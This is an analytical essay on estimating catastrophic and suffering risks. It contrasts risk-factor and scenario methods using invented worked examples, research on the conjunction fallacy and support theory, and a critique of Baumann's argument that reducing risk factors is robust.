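This example uses invented numbers and assumes that only two risk factors matter and that they are independent. A great-power war has a probability of 0.3 over the century. Weak prevention, meaning that governments make little effort to avert catastrophes, has a probability of 0.5. The risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent if neither factor is present, 3 per cent if only one is, and 15 per cent if both are.

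| War | Weak prevention | Chance of this combination | Risk of catastrophe | Points added to the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 35% | 1% | 0.35 |
| Yes | No | 15% | 3% | 0.45 |
| No | Yes | 35% | 3% | 1.05 |
| Yes | Yes | 15% | 15% | 2.25 |
| | | | **Total** | **4.10** |

If we remove war, prevention is weak half the time, with a risk of 3 per cent, and adequate the other half, with a risk of 1 per cent. The total falls to 2.0 per cent, so war contributes 2.1 points. If we remove weak prevention instead, the total falls to 1.6 per cent, so weak prevention contributes 2.5 points. The two contributions sum to 4.6 points, which is more than the total risk. Removing both factors lowers the risk by only 3.1 points, because a risk of 1 per cent remains without either.

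The extra 1.5 points come from cases in which war and weak prevention coincide. Each factor alone adds 2 points to the risk. With both, the risk is 15 per cent, which is 10 points higher than if their effects simply added up. The factors coincide 15 per cent of the time, so these 10 points add 1.5 points to the total risk. Removing either factor would eliminate those 1.5 points, so both factors' contributions include them.

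In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord says that the shares of different factors need not add up to one, and that after you eliminate one factor, eliminating the next may reduce risk by less than you expected. In the example, a government that had already ended the danger of war would reduce the total risk by 1.0 point, not 2.5, by fixing prevention. A peace institute and a disaster agency could each give a budget committee an accurate figure for its own contribution, but adding the two figures would be a mistake.

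The committee could average the reduction in risk from removing each factor over the two orders of removal. War would then get 1.35 points and weak prevention 1.75, which add up to 3.1. This divides the credit neatly, but neither figure is the amount by which removing that factor would actually reduce the risk.

Overlap also complicates a spending rule that *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* quotes from the book. If nobody knows which risks are easier to reduce, Ord would give each one resources in proportion to its contribution to the total risk. This is straightforward for scenarios that don't overlap, but with factors, the money spent on ending war changes how much is worth spending on prevention.

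A factor's contribution to the risk is also different from how often the factor is present when a catastrophe occurs. In the example, war is present in 66 per cent of catastrophes (2.7 of the 4.1 percentage points of risk), but removing it would prevent only 51 per cent of them. The risk averages 9 per cent with war and 2 per cent without it, so about two in nine of the catastrophes that occur alongside a war would have happened anyway. Similarly, a few of the smokers who develop lung cancer would have developed it without smoking. This assumes that war causes the extra risk and doesn't merely accompany it, which would need separate evidence.

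### Baumann's guess about combined factors

Baumann suspects that s-risk factors combine much as war and weak prevention do here. In his 2019 post for CLR, he guesses that a world with all four of his factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with only one, because things that go well can partly make up for one that goes wrong. If few people care about preventing suffering but political institutions give some weight to everyone's values, those few might still get their way on cheap protective measures. If values are polarised and nobody is working on prevention, enforcing a basic rule against deliberately harming others might still avert the worst outcomes. A lack of advanced technology would also limit the damage.

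The example fits the guess, since 15 per cent is five times 3 per cent but there are only twice as many factors. The 15 per cent is invented, so the example isn't evidence for the guess. But we can change the numbers to see what the guess requires.

If every factor added 2 points to a starting risk of 1 per cent, one factor would give 3 per cent and four would give 9 per cent. That is three times as much, so Baumann would be wrong. If every factor instead multiplied the risk by the same amount, he would be right as long as each one raised the risk by about 60 per cent or more, which isn't a very demanding condition.

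Some factors probably don't add to each other's effects. Suppose the risk was 1 per cent with neither war nor weak prevention, and 3 per cent with either or both. If the total risk was 2.3 per cent, removing war might lower it by 0.3 percentage points and removing weak prevention by 0.7, but removing both would lower it by 1.3. Removing one factor at a time would understate its importance, because the other could still raise the risk to 3 per cent.

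Baumann's post gives ignorance, an arms race and indifference as reasons for a lack of prevention. Any one of them might be enough, and if so, adding another would make little difference. His argument about compensation applies where one safeguard can make up for the failure of another, so that a disaster happens only if several fail. Whether risk grows faster than the number of factors therefore depends partly on how someone draws up the list. Baumann's guess that it does would be less plausible if he had listed those three reasons as separate factors.

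How much an interaction matters also depends on how common the factors are. Ord is wary of arguments about "double catastrophes", in which two disasters strike together and do what neither could do alone. If the disasters are independent and each has a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of both is only 1 in 10,000. If both factors in the example had a probability of 1 per cent, their interaction would add 0.001 points to the total instead of 1.5.

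This is a good reason to doubt stories about a supervolcano erupting during a pandemic, but it is a weaker objection to Baumann, whose factors are conditions that could easily last for decades. These factors might also tend to occur together. Suppose war and weak prevention coincided 25 per cent of the time instead of 15, while each remained as likely and as dangerous as before. The total risk would rise from 4.1 to 5.1 per cent.

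### The same total divided by scenario

Another analyst could divide the same 4.1 per cent by scenario. Suppose she describes three: a nuclear war followed by a famine from which civilisation never recovers, an engineered pandemic, and a permanent worldwide tyranny. She puts everything else in Kaplan and Garrick's extra row. The first column of figures in the table gives her division, and the other two show how much risk would remain in each scenario if we removed one of the factors. These numbers are also invented, but they are consistent with the earlier ones.

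| Scenario | Risk now (points) | Without war | Without weak prevention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear war and famine | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Permanent tyranny | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Unlisted scenarios | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Total** | **4.1** | **2.0** | **1.6** |

An analyst who had only the "risk now" column could see that the figures add up to the total risk and that about a third of it lies in scenarios she hasn't described. The descriptions would also suggest precautions, such as storing food or watching for new pathogens. But she would probably underrate war, because only one of her scenarios has war in its name, and it accounts for 1.2 points. Ending war would remove another 0.9 points across the other rows, including 0.4 points from scenarios she hasn't thought of.

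The factor method alone gives only the bottom row. Someone with only these three totals would know that fixing prevention would reduce the total risk more than ending war would, and that both reductions include risk from the unlisted scenarios. She would not know that two thirds of the pandemic risk would remain without war, or what makes up the 1 per cent that would remain with both factors gone. She also couldn't tell that stored food might save civilisation after a war, because famine doesn't appear in her calculation.

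The factor method does not solve the problem of unlisted scenarios, because somebody still has to estimate the figures of 3 and 15 per cent. An analyst who does this by thinking through the ways a war could lead to catastrophe will leave out the ways she can't think of, just as the scenario writer does. She could instead judge each figure as a whole and so leave some room for the unknown, as Ord seems to do with his tenth, but then she will find it hard to explain why the answer is 15 per cent and not 8. The scenario writer's figures can also be wrong, since people often misjudge the probability of a detailed story.

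### How engineers recover factors from scenarios

Nuclear engineers routinely calculate the importance of a factor from a list of scenarios. They start with events that could lead to core damage in a reactor, such as a pipe break or the loss of outside power, and follow what happens as each safety system works or fails. This gives them a very large number of combinations of failures, each enough to damage the core. The same backup generator may appear in many of them. To measure its importance, an engineer sets its chance of failure to zero throughout the model and recalculates the total risk. The old total divided by the new one is the generator's "risk-reduction worth", one of several figures that engineers call importance measures.

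In the example, the risk-reduction worth of war is 4.1 divided by 2.0, or 2.05, and that of weak prevention is 4.1 divided by 1.6, or about 2.56. This ratio gives the same information as the contribution. It also avoids the mistake of counting how often war is present, because the engineer recalculates the risk without war.

Engineers also calculate a part's "risk-achievement worth" by assuming that the part has certainly failed and dividing the resulting total risk by the present total. If war were certain, the total risk in the example would be 9.0 per cent, about 2.2 times what it is now. If weak prevention were certain, it would be 6.6 per cent, or 1.6 times. War therefore ranks higher on this measure, even though eliminating weak prevention would reduce the total risk more than eliminating war.

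Small reductions in probability also lower total risk more for war than for weak prevention. Cutting the probability of war by one percentage point, from 30 to 29 per cent, lowers total risk by 0.07 points, while the same cut in the probability of weak prevention lowers it by 0.05. A government that could reduce either probability only slightly, at equal cost, should therefore work on war, even though weak prevention contributes more to total risk. Ord makes the related point that one person's work will hardly change a factor, even a very large one, if almost everything in society affects it.

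Importance measures cover only the scenarios used to calculate them. If the analyst used only her three named scenarios, which total 2.7 points, war and weak prevention would seem equally important, because removing either one would lower the total to 1.0 point. Weak prevention ranks higher overall only because of the unlisted scenarios, where removing it lowers the risk by 0.8 points and removing war lowers it by 0.4.

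The method also works better for generators than for the broad conditions on Baumann's and Ord's lists. A generator has its own probability of failure in the model, whereas careless management appears only as higher probabilities of failure for generators, valves and inspections. An engineer who sets one probability at a time to zero therefore won't notice it. She would have to change all of them together, so she must already suspect carelessness and have some estimate of its effect on each part. Someone with a large collection of catastrophe scenarios would have the same trouble with international tension, which makes many of the events in them more likely but may not be an event in any of them.

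## The argument that detailed scenarios are improbable and easily overrated

Baumann begins his 2019 post for CLR by explaining why it is about risk factors. Considering individual scenarios of how s-risks could occur, he writes, "tends to be highly speculative". He doesn't expand on this, and if he only means that evidence about the far future is scarce, the same is true of his risk factors. But work on the psychology of judgement supports a more specific argument against detailed scenarios. It has three premises:

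1. Each detail that an author adds to a scenario can only lower its probability, or at best leave it unchanged.
2. People often judge the more detailed story to be more probable.
3. Analysts who build on such stories will therefore put their effort in the wrong places.

### Why detail lowers probability

The claim about added detail is a theorem, known as the conjunction rule. For any two events A and B:

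P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

The probability that two events, A and B, both happen can't be higher than the probability that A happens, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which A happens. This is true whether or not the events are independent.

The U-2 scenario from the Cuban Missile Crisis illustrates how quickly the probability can fall. The table starts from the moment the plane strays into Soviet airspace, and its figures are invented.

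| Step | Probability if the earlier steps have happened | Probability of the story so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet fighters reach the plane before it leaves | 50% | 50% |
| They shoot it down | 50% | 25% |
| The American pilots fire back | 50% | 12.5% |
| Moscow takes the skirmish for an attack | 20% | 2.5% |
| Both sides launch their missiles | 50% | 1.25% |
| The survivors never rebuild an industrial society | 10% | 0.125% |

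None of the steps is outlandish, but the whole story has a probability of only one in 800. Suppose the author adds that Moscow misreads the skirmish because a radar station has just mistaken a flock of birds for bombers. The story becomes easier to believe because the detail explains a puzzling decision. But if birds would cause only a tenth of such misreadings, the story's probability falls to one in 8,000.

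The rule that adding details makes a scenario less probable also applies to scenarios that come true. In September 1962, an exact description of the coming Cuban missile crisis, including a spy plane lost over the Arctic, would have deserved a tiny probability. A well-made scenario can therefore be very improbable, and the problem arises when people don't notice how improbable it is.

### Experiments on the conjunction fallacy

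Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people follow the rule. In their best-known experiment, 142 undergraduates read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. The students had to say whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85 per cent chose the second option. Tversky and Kahneman call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. They think people judge how well each description fits their picture of Linda and treat that fit as a probability. When the researchers said only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the rule.

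The error persisted when the question format gave students no reason to take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman asked another group to rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, and 82 per cent still rated the feminist bank teller higher. The error was less common when the wording was "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" (57 per cent) and when students chose which statement to bet on (56 per cent). Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, it fell to 36 per cent.

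Knowledge of the subject protected people from this error less than knowledge of statistics did. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital doctors to rank a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood. One patient, for example, had a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath but very rarely partial paralysis. In problems of this kind, the doctors ranked the rare and typical symptoms together as more likely than the rare symptom alone 91 per cent of the time.

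These problems depend on stereotypes, whereas scenarios mostly depend on causes. In a problem closer to storytelling, students read about Mr P., a mild-mannered importer with a smuggling conviction, and ranked what a police investigation might find. When one possible finding was that he had killed an employee, 23 per cent ranked it as more likely than that he was a drug addict. When the finding was that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, 50 per cent did. The motive excludes killings for revenge or in self-defence, so it can only lower the probability. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive has this effect when it is plausible but doesn't come to mind unprompted, which is the kind of detail a skilled scenario writer looks for.

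Their most relevant experiment took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Some of them estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations during 1983. The others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and the suspension together. (These are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating.)

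The effect was smaller for a question about oil. The forecasters gave a probability of 0.22 per cent to a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption, and 0.36 per cent to the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that a fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices, so mentioning them raises the estimate less. They had found a similar pattern among 245 students a few months earlier. The students gave 2.2 per cent to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1 per cent to an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

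No forecaster in Istanbul saw both versions of a question, so none of them contradicted themselves. The averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was wrong. A reader commenting on *Burdensome Details* (Yudkowsky 2007), a later essay about the experiment, suggested that the mention of Poland may have given the forecasters useful information. If an invasion was the only likely cause of a break in relations, and nobody who saw the shorter question thought of it, then 0.14 per cent was too low, and the detailed version helped forecasters by bringing an invasion to mind.

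Tversky and Kahneman favour a different explanation. People naturally ask how likely a break would be if the Soviet Union invaded, and the answer, which may be quite high, raises their estimate of the probability that both events happen. The two explanations are compatible, but they have different implications for the use of scenarios. Analysts should distrust their scenarios if the longer question misled people, but write more of them if people asked the shorter question thought of too few possibilities.

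### Yudkowsky's advice about futurists

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, argues for distrusting detailed scenarios. In *Burdensome Details* he imagines a futurist who describes how China refuses to abide by an international control agreement, an arms race follows, and humanity descends into a war fought with nanotechnology. Yudkowsky asks how the futurist knows that it will be China. Evidence that nanotechnology is dangerous supports only that claim, but because the futurist presents it alongside the others, readers may feel that the evidence supports them all.

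He recommends that people treat every "and" in a prediction as a reason to lower its probability. One way is to measure improbability in bits, where each bit halves the probability. His example is a 1981 experiment in which 68 per cent of participants thought President Reagan more likely to support unwed mothers and cut aid to local governments than to support unwed mothers at all. Suppose the cut has a probability of one in two, or one bit, and the support one in 16, or four bits. If the two are independent, the probability of both is one in 32, or five bits. People seem instead to average the two claims, so that the believable cut makes up for the unbelievable support.

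Yudkowsky thinks the forecasters should have cut their estimate on the Istanbul question at least fourfold. The average estimate for the invasion and the break together was about 3.4 times the average for the break alone. Dividing it by 3.4 would only have made the two estimates equal, and the true probability of both events must be lower than that of the break alone unless an invasion was the only possible cause. A fourfold cut is therefore modest, provided that 0.14 per cent was about right for the break alone.

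### What a list of possibilities leaves out

People also misjudge what a list of scenarios leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this with a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full diagram had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems. Participants divided 100 imagined failures among the branches. Some saw a version without three of the named branches and should have assigned those branches' share to "all other problems".

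*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the results. The table shows the percentage of failures that each group put under "all other problems".

| Group and missing branches | With the full diagram | Correct share with branches missing | Share given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8 | 46.8 | 14.0 |
| Students: battery, fuel, other engine problems | 7.8 | 61.1 | 22.7 |
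| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0 | 44.1 | 21.5 |

"Correct" here means consistent with the answers of people who saw the full diagram, since nobody compared the answers with real breakdowns. The students moved only a small part of the missing share and gave most of that share to the branches they could still see.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, as almost as insensitive to missing branches as the students. This seems a little harsh, because when the same branches were missing, the mechanics moved about 40 per cent of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with about 16 per cent for the students, though the comparison included only 29 mechanics. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but did not adjust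 completely.

The mistake may not always be irrational. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible causes. People may fail to think of the missing problems (availability), be unsure which branch a problem belongs to (ambiguity), or trust that whoever drew the diagram included the main problems (credibility). That trust would be sensible with a repair manual but not with a list of global catastrophes, because the analyst may not know the main problems either. Whatever the cause, someone who reads three vivid catastrophe scenarios will probably assign too little probability to the unlisted ones.

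### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation for such results in *Support Theory* (1994). In ordinary probability theory, an event has the same probability however one describes it. Tversky and Koehler instead attach judged probability to descriptions. Each description has a degree of support, s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is:

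s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Unpacking a description, or naming some of the cases it covers, usually increases its support because it reminds people of cases they had overlooked or makes those cases more vivid. Suppose "a nuclear war this century" has a support of 10 for someone and "no nuclear war this century" has 90, so she gives war a probability of 10 per cent. An analyst then asks her about a war that starts by accident, over a territorial dispute or in any other way, and those parts have supports of 8, 5 and 4. The total is 17, so her answer rises to about 16 per cent, although the question covers the same wars. If the analyst instead unpacked the ways peace might last, her answer would fall.

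Tversky and Koehler considered whether people treat the researcher's list as a hint about what is likely. To rule this out, they asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The researcher had not chosen the number, so it couldn't be a hint. The percentages for the different digits still summed to more than 100.

The theory accounts for the car experiment, because problems lose support when they are grouped under "all other problems". In a second study by Fischhoff and colleagues, people who saw the incomplete diagram also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. Unpacking differs from the conjunction fallacy, since naming more ways to reach an outcome does not make the outcome narrower. But both effects tend to raise the judged probability of whatever a scenario describes.

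In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reports a similar problem among political experts. His main finding was that "foxes", who are open-minded and draw on many ideas, predict better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a 2006 post for Econlib, points to an exception near the end of the book. Consultants sell scenario exercises as a cure for overconfidence, and ask their clients to build full stories about a wide range of futures. When Tetlock had experts do this, they gave mutually exclusive futures probabilities that summed to more than one. Foxes were more susceptible, presumably because they could see how almost any of the stories might come true.

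If an expert gives each of three mutually exclusive futures a 50 per cent chance, at least one of the figures is too high. This makes Tetlock's result clearer evidence of overrating than the Istanbul experiment, where the lower estimate might have been the mistaken one. The exercises may still have helped the experts notice futures they had neglected, but the experts would then have had to scale their figures down to total 100 per cent.

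### Disputes about the psychology

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many of these biases disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities, for example by asking how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins reviews the 1996 exchange between the two sides. He sympathises with Gigerenzer's approach, but much less with his wish to discredit the earlier findings. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found several ways to make the error less common when asking about heart attacks in a health survey.

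Gigerenzer's remedy is harder to apply to existential risk, because there is no sample of civilisations to count. An analyst can imagine 1,000 possible futures and ask how many end in a nuclear war that begins by accident. This might remind her that such futures are a subset of those that end in nuclear war, but she still has to estimate the number by judgement.

People may also use the word "probable" loosely, to mean something like "believable". Tversky and Kahneman tested this by having students bet on rolls of a die, without mentioning probability. The die had four green faces and two red ones, and students won $25 if the sequence of colours they picked appeared somewhere in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, so whenever the longer sequence appeared, the shorter one did too. Among the 125 students who played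 for real money, 65 per cent chose the longer sequence.

The claim that unpacking raises judged probability is less well supported. Wisniewski and his co-authors found that unpacking can lower the estimate when the named case is untypical. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, challenged a different part of support theory, the implication that a person's probabilities for an event and its opposite sum to one. They found sums both above and below one.

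The result about untypical cases matters for catastrophe research, where many scenarios sound strange. Someone who hears about extinction "through runaway nanotechnology or in any other way" might judge it less likely than someone who hears only about extinction. A detailed scenario can therefore make people underrate a danger if it reminds them of science fiction.

### A scenario as an example of a class

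Defenders of scenarios can accept the conjunction rule but deny that it matters much. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people who write detailed scenarios usually mean that something similar will happen, not that events will match every detail. *Frankenstein* has almost no chance of coming true as written, but it is a clearer warning about reckless experiments than a general statement would be. Similarly, the U-2 scenario can stand for every war that begins when a government misreads an accident. Stray planes, faulty radar or exercises that look like attacks could all start such a war, and its probability may be far higher than one in 800.

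This is a good reply if the author says which details matter. An analyst who uses the U-2 story to argue for a telephone line between the two governments doesn't need the northern lights, because the line would help after many other accidents too. But if Yudkowsky's futurist recommends sanctions against China, the recommendation depends on China's role, so the futurist needs evidence for that detail. The same reader admitted that audiences may take the fictional details for the substance of the claim.

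The reply doesn't solve the psychological problem either. An analyst estimating the probability of the whole class may still be thinking of the story. She can at least check her figures for consistency by estimating the class first and then making sure she gives no story within it a higher probability.

### Many separate paths

An outcome can also be probable even if every path to it is improbable. If there were 40 mutually exclusive ways for a nuclear war to begin, each with a probability of 0.25 per cent, the total probability would be 10 per cent. Showing that one of them is unlikely would give almost no reason to think that nuclear war is unlikely.

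Tversky and Kahneman also warn that people who judge probability by scenarios will think an outcome more likely if it follows from a series of likely steps, such as the success of a careful plan, than if it can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure, even when the two are equally probable. A catastrophe may well be an outcome of the second sort, in which case scenario thinking could make people underrate the total danger while overrating the particular disaster they have read about.

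However, an argument from many paths can also exaggerate the risk. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the EA Forum, points out that small errors build up when an analyst combines many small probabilities. If she thinks of 100 independent paths to a catastrophe and gives each a 1 per cent chance because she is uncomfortable going lower, she will estimate about a 63 per cent chance that at least one happens, even if most of them are nearly impossible. Unpacking makes this worse, because each path seems more likely once she has described it.

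### The multiple-stage fallacy

People who know about the conjunction fallacy may try to correct for it by splitting a prediction into steps and multiplying their probabilities. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, gives an example of how this can go wrong. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential candidate, and put his chance at 2 per cent, which is about what six stages at 50 per cent each would give. Trump won the nomination the following year.

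A single result can't prove that 2 per cent was too low, but there are reasons to expect this method to give estimates that are too low. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's first reason, that the analyst must estimate each step as if all the earlier ones had already happened. A candidate who has survived four stages has turned out to be stronger than he looked, so he has a better chance at the fifth. Similarly, in the U-2 scenario, an analyst thinking of an ordinary week in the Cold War might give Moscow a 20 per cent chance of mistaking a skirmish for an attack. But in a week when both sides' pilots are already shooting at each other, the figure might be 60 per cent, which would triple the probability of the whole scenario to about one in 270.

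Underestimates of each step's probability also compound. If six steps each have a true probability of 90 per cent, the chance that all of them happen is about 53 per cent. An analyst who is wary of overconfidence and gives each one 70 per cent will get about 12 per cent. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of Trump in late March 2016, when prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at about 75 per cent. That implied roughly an 80 per cent chance of winning enough delegates, and then a 90 per cent chance of getting through the convention. Someone who refused to use such high figures could make almost any event seem improbable by dividing it into enough steps.

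Another error is to treat a step as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. The U-2 story depends on the American pilots firing back, but a nuclear war could start even if they didn't.

These objections apply when a critic breaks someone's scenario into steps, multiplies cautious guesses at their probabilities, and treats the tiny product as the probability of the outcome. The conjunction rule itself is sound, and multiplying gives the right answer if the inputs are right.

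### How much of the argument survives

The conjunction rule still holds after these replies, but it limits only the probability of the exact story. The replies weaken the claim that people overrate detailed stories without refuting it. The error is common, even among experts, but training and better questions reduce it, and a strange enough story may have the opposite effect. The best reason for concern is that Tetlock's experts, who were professionals doing the kind of exercise that consultants recommend, ended up with probabilities that could not all be right.

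Whether detailed scenarios lead to wasted effort depends on how people use them. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. They object to scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities. A government that funds defences against the three disasters it has read about, in proportion to how likely they seem, could easily neglect other risks. The argument is much weaker against uses of scenarios that don't require probability estimates. None of these experiments measured how people allocate money or research time, so the step from biased estimates to wasted effort is an inference.

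The argument does not automatically favour risk factors, because estimates of their contributions to risk may also rest on scenarios. Support theory predicts that an analyst who describes in detail six ways a great-power war could lead to catastrophe will raise her estimate of the war's contribution, even if she already knew about all six.

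## The argument that reducing risk factors helps across many futures

Baumann's main argument for studying risk factors, which he set out when he revised his list in 2022, is that we can do something useful without knowing which s-risks, if any, will arise. Even an analyst who judged the probability of every scenario correctly would not know this. There are many possible s-risks, but some conditions, such as hostility between powerful groups, would make most of them more likely or more severe. Baumann thinks people can assess these conditions more easily than the outcomes. He concludes that reducing them is a robust intervention, meaning one we can expect to help across many different futures.

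He compares this to advice about healthy living. A doctor can tell a healthy thirty-year-old to eat well and exercise without knowing whether heart disease, diabetes or cancer will threaten him later, because these habits lower the risk of all three. Tse makes the same point about a single factor by comparing great-power conflict to tobacco, while Baumann uses the point to defend a general strategy.

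The analogy also suggests when general advice isn't enough. If a scan shows a tumour, the doctor will treat it as well as recommending a healthier diet. AI is in roughly the tumour's position in Ord's estimates, where it makes up about 60 per cent of his total risk. Someone who accepts those figures has a strong reason to work on AI risk directly. Baumann's argument is more persuasive if the risk is spread thinly over many possibilities, as it may be for s-risks.

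### Factors that could work in either direction

The argument applies only to conditions that worsen most possible outcomes without greatly improving the rest. Even in medicine, this requirement isn't always met. A doctor can't advise every patient to lose weight, for example, because being very thin is also dangerous, so she first has to know how much the patient weighs.

Economic growth may follow a similar pattern. In *The Precipice*, Ord suggests looking for risk factors among things that strain humanity or impair its decisions, and lists global economic stagnation as an example. Critics have objected that he seems too sure of this. Stagnation could raise existential risk by making countries fight over a fixed stock of wealth, but it could also delay dangerous technologies and give governments time to prepare. Growth might lower risk while the world is poor but raise it once the world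 is rich. Ord acknowledges elsewhere in the book that a variable can raise existential risk over one part of its range and lower it over another, so that it can't be classified simply as a risk factor or a security factor.

Suppose humanity has to get through a dangerous period before it learns to control its technologies. In an invented example, a fast-growing world might face a risk of 0.2 per cent a year for 50 years, or about 10 per cent in total. A stagnating world might face half the annual risk but take 200 years to get through the period, for a total of about 18 per cent, which would make stagnation a risk factor. If it took only 60 years, the total would be about 6 per cent, and stagnation would be a security factor. An analyst therefore can't classify stagnation without a view about how growth affects the length of the dangerous period.

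Advanced technology comes first on both of Baumann's lists, but he grants that humanity could not prevent some s-risks without it. For example, if natural processes cause vast suffering among animals on other planets, only a civilisation capable of space travel could help them. Technology can also remove the reason for causing harm. In *Common ground for longtermists*, Baumann (2020) gives the example of cultured meat, meat grown from cells, which would let people keep their diets without raising animals for slaughter.

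Baumann lists advanced technology as a risk factor but does not recommend opposing it. It may be a risk factor in the same way that old age is one for most diseases. Doctors can't reduce a patient's age, but they use it to decide whom to examine. Similarly, we could use the level of technology to judge when the other risk factors matter most, rather than simply trying to reduce it.

Compassion poses a different problem because it might increase deliberate harm, a concern raised in Baumann's 2019 post for CLR. For example, a government that will pay any ransom to free hostages gives kidnappers a reason to take more. But a government could care just as much about hostages and refuse to pay, so the danger comes from compassion combined with a willingness to give in to threats.

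In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction*, Knutsson (2025) nevertheless suggests that compassion may be an especially desirable trait for reducing s-risks. Whether he is right depends partly on how much future suffering would be deliberate rather than a by-product of something else. If nearly all of it would be a by-product, as most suffering on farms is today, the threat problem would not be a strong reason against promoting compassion.

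Even a factor that consistently raises or lowers the risk of one kind of disaster may have the opposite effect on another. Knutsson points out that something can be a risk factor for s-risks without being harmful overall, and that measures against one risk may increase a different one. Settling other planets could protect humanity from a disaster on Earth, which would make it a security factor against extinction, but Baumann's 2022 list includes it as a risk factor for s-risks. Someone who wants to avoid both outcomes has to weigh the two risks against each other.

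Hostility between great powers holds up better under this test than the other examples do. It would be strange to expect war to prevent catastrophes more often than it contributes to them, although a war could destroy a laboratory where someone was about to build something worse. The argument from robustness is therefore sound for only some factors, and analysts have to check each one.

### Whether conditions are easier to assess than outcomes

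To assess a risk factor, an analyst has to find out at least how much of it there is now, how that will change, and how strongly it affects the outcome. Only the first of these is clearly easier than predicting catastrophes, as illustrated by polarisation, a factor on Baumann's 2019 list.

Political scientists in the United States have for decades asked voters to rate each party from 0 to 100. The gap between a voter's ratings of her own party and the other one measures hostility, and repeated surveys show whether it is growing. This method works over a few decades, but over centuries the parties will disappear, and the countries may too. The surveys also record what ordinary voters feel, whereas s-risks may depend on what a handful of rulers or companies want.

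A measure that lasted for centuries would have to be more abstract, and the choice of measure could determine the result. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, European Catholics and Protestants fought long wars in which religion played a large part. Catholics and Protestants today still disagree about the authority of the pope and much else, but they mostly live together peacefully. An index of how much their beliefs differ would show much less change than an index of how willing they are to kill one another. Baumann's 2019 description combines divergent values with a lack of understanding for other perspectives, so an analyst would have to decide how to weight them.

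The second task, forecasting the factor, is harder still. Nobody in 1700 could have predicted how hostile the great powers would be in 2000, or which wars would break out. The future level of a risk factor may be no easier to predict than other outcomes. An analyst could avoid this problem by considering only the near future, but then she needs a reason to think that a fall in hostility this decade will still matter later. It will if the fall lasts, for instance because treaties preserve it, or if the most dangerous period comes soon.

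Baumann's post for CLR leaves much of this for later research, including how likely each factor is to arise, how powerful AI would change it, and how best to reduce it in practice. The medical analogy is weakest on the last question, since nobody can follow a group of civilisations as doctors follow patients.

So Baumann's claim is true of present conditions, and it is still useful. A government can more easily check whether it has a working channel of communication with a rival than predict whether the two countries will fight in 2080.

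### Acting on futures that nobody has described

Reducing a risk factor may also help in scenarios that analysts have not thought of. Exercise protects a patient against diseases his doctor has never considered, and peace might protect humanity in the same way. This would be a large advantage over measures aimed at a particular scenario, such as a vaccine against one virus.

History offers some support. A diplomat who tried to reduce hostility between the great powers in 1930 could not have been thinking of nuclear weapons in any detail, since scientists did not discover nuclear fission until the end of 1938. If he had succeeded, he would still have reduced the danger from those weapons. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, makes a similar argument about an altruist in 1800. She might have guessed that peace, careful reflection, wisdom and institutions that benefit everyone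 were important, and promoting them would probably have been close to the best thing she could do.

But it is easy to pick the guesses that turned out well. In the early twentieth century, many educated reformers in Britain and the United States believed that bad heredity was a cause of crime, poverty and illness. They thought it worsened most social problems, so reducing it would help whatever the future held. American states went on to sterilise more than 60,000 people under eugenics laws. The reformers' claim was as broad as Baumann's, but it was not true.

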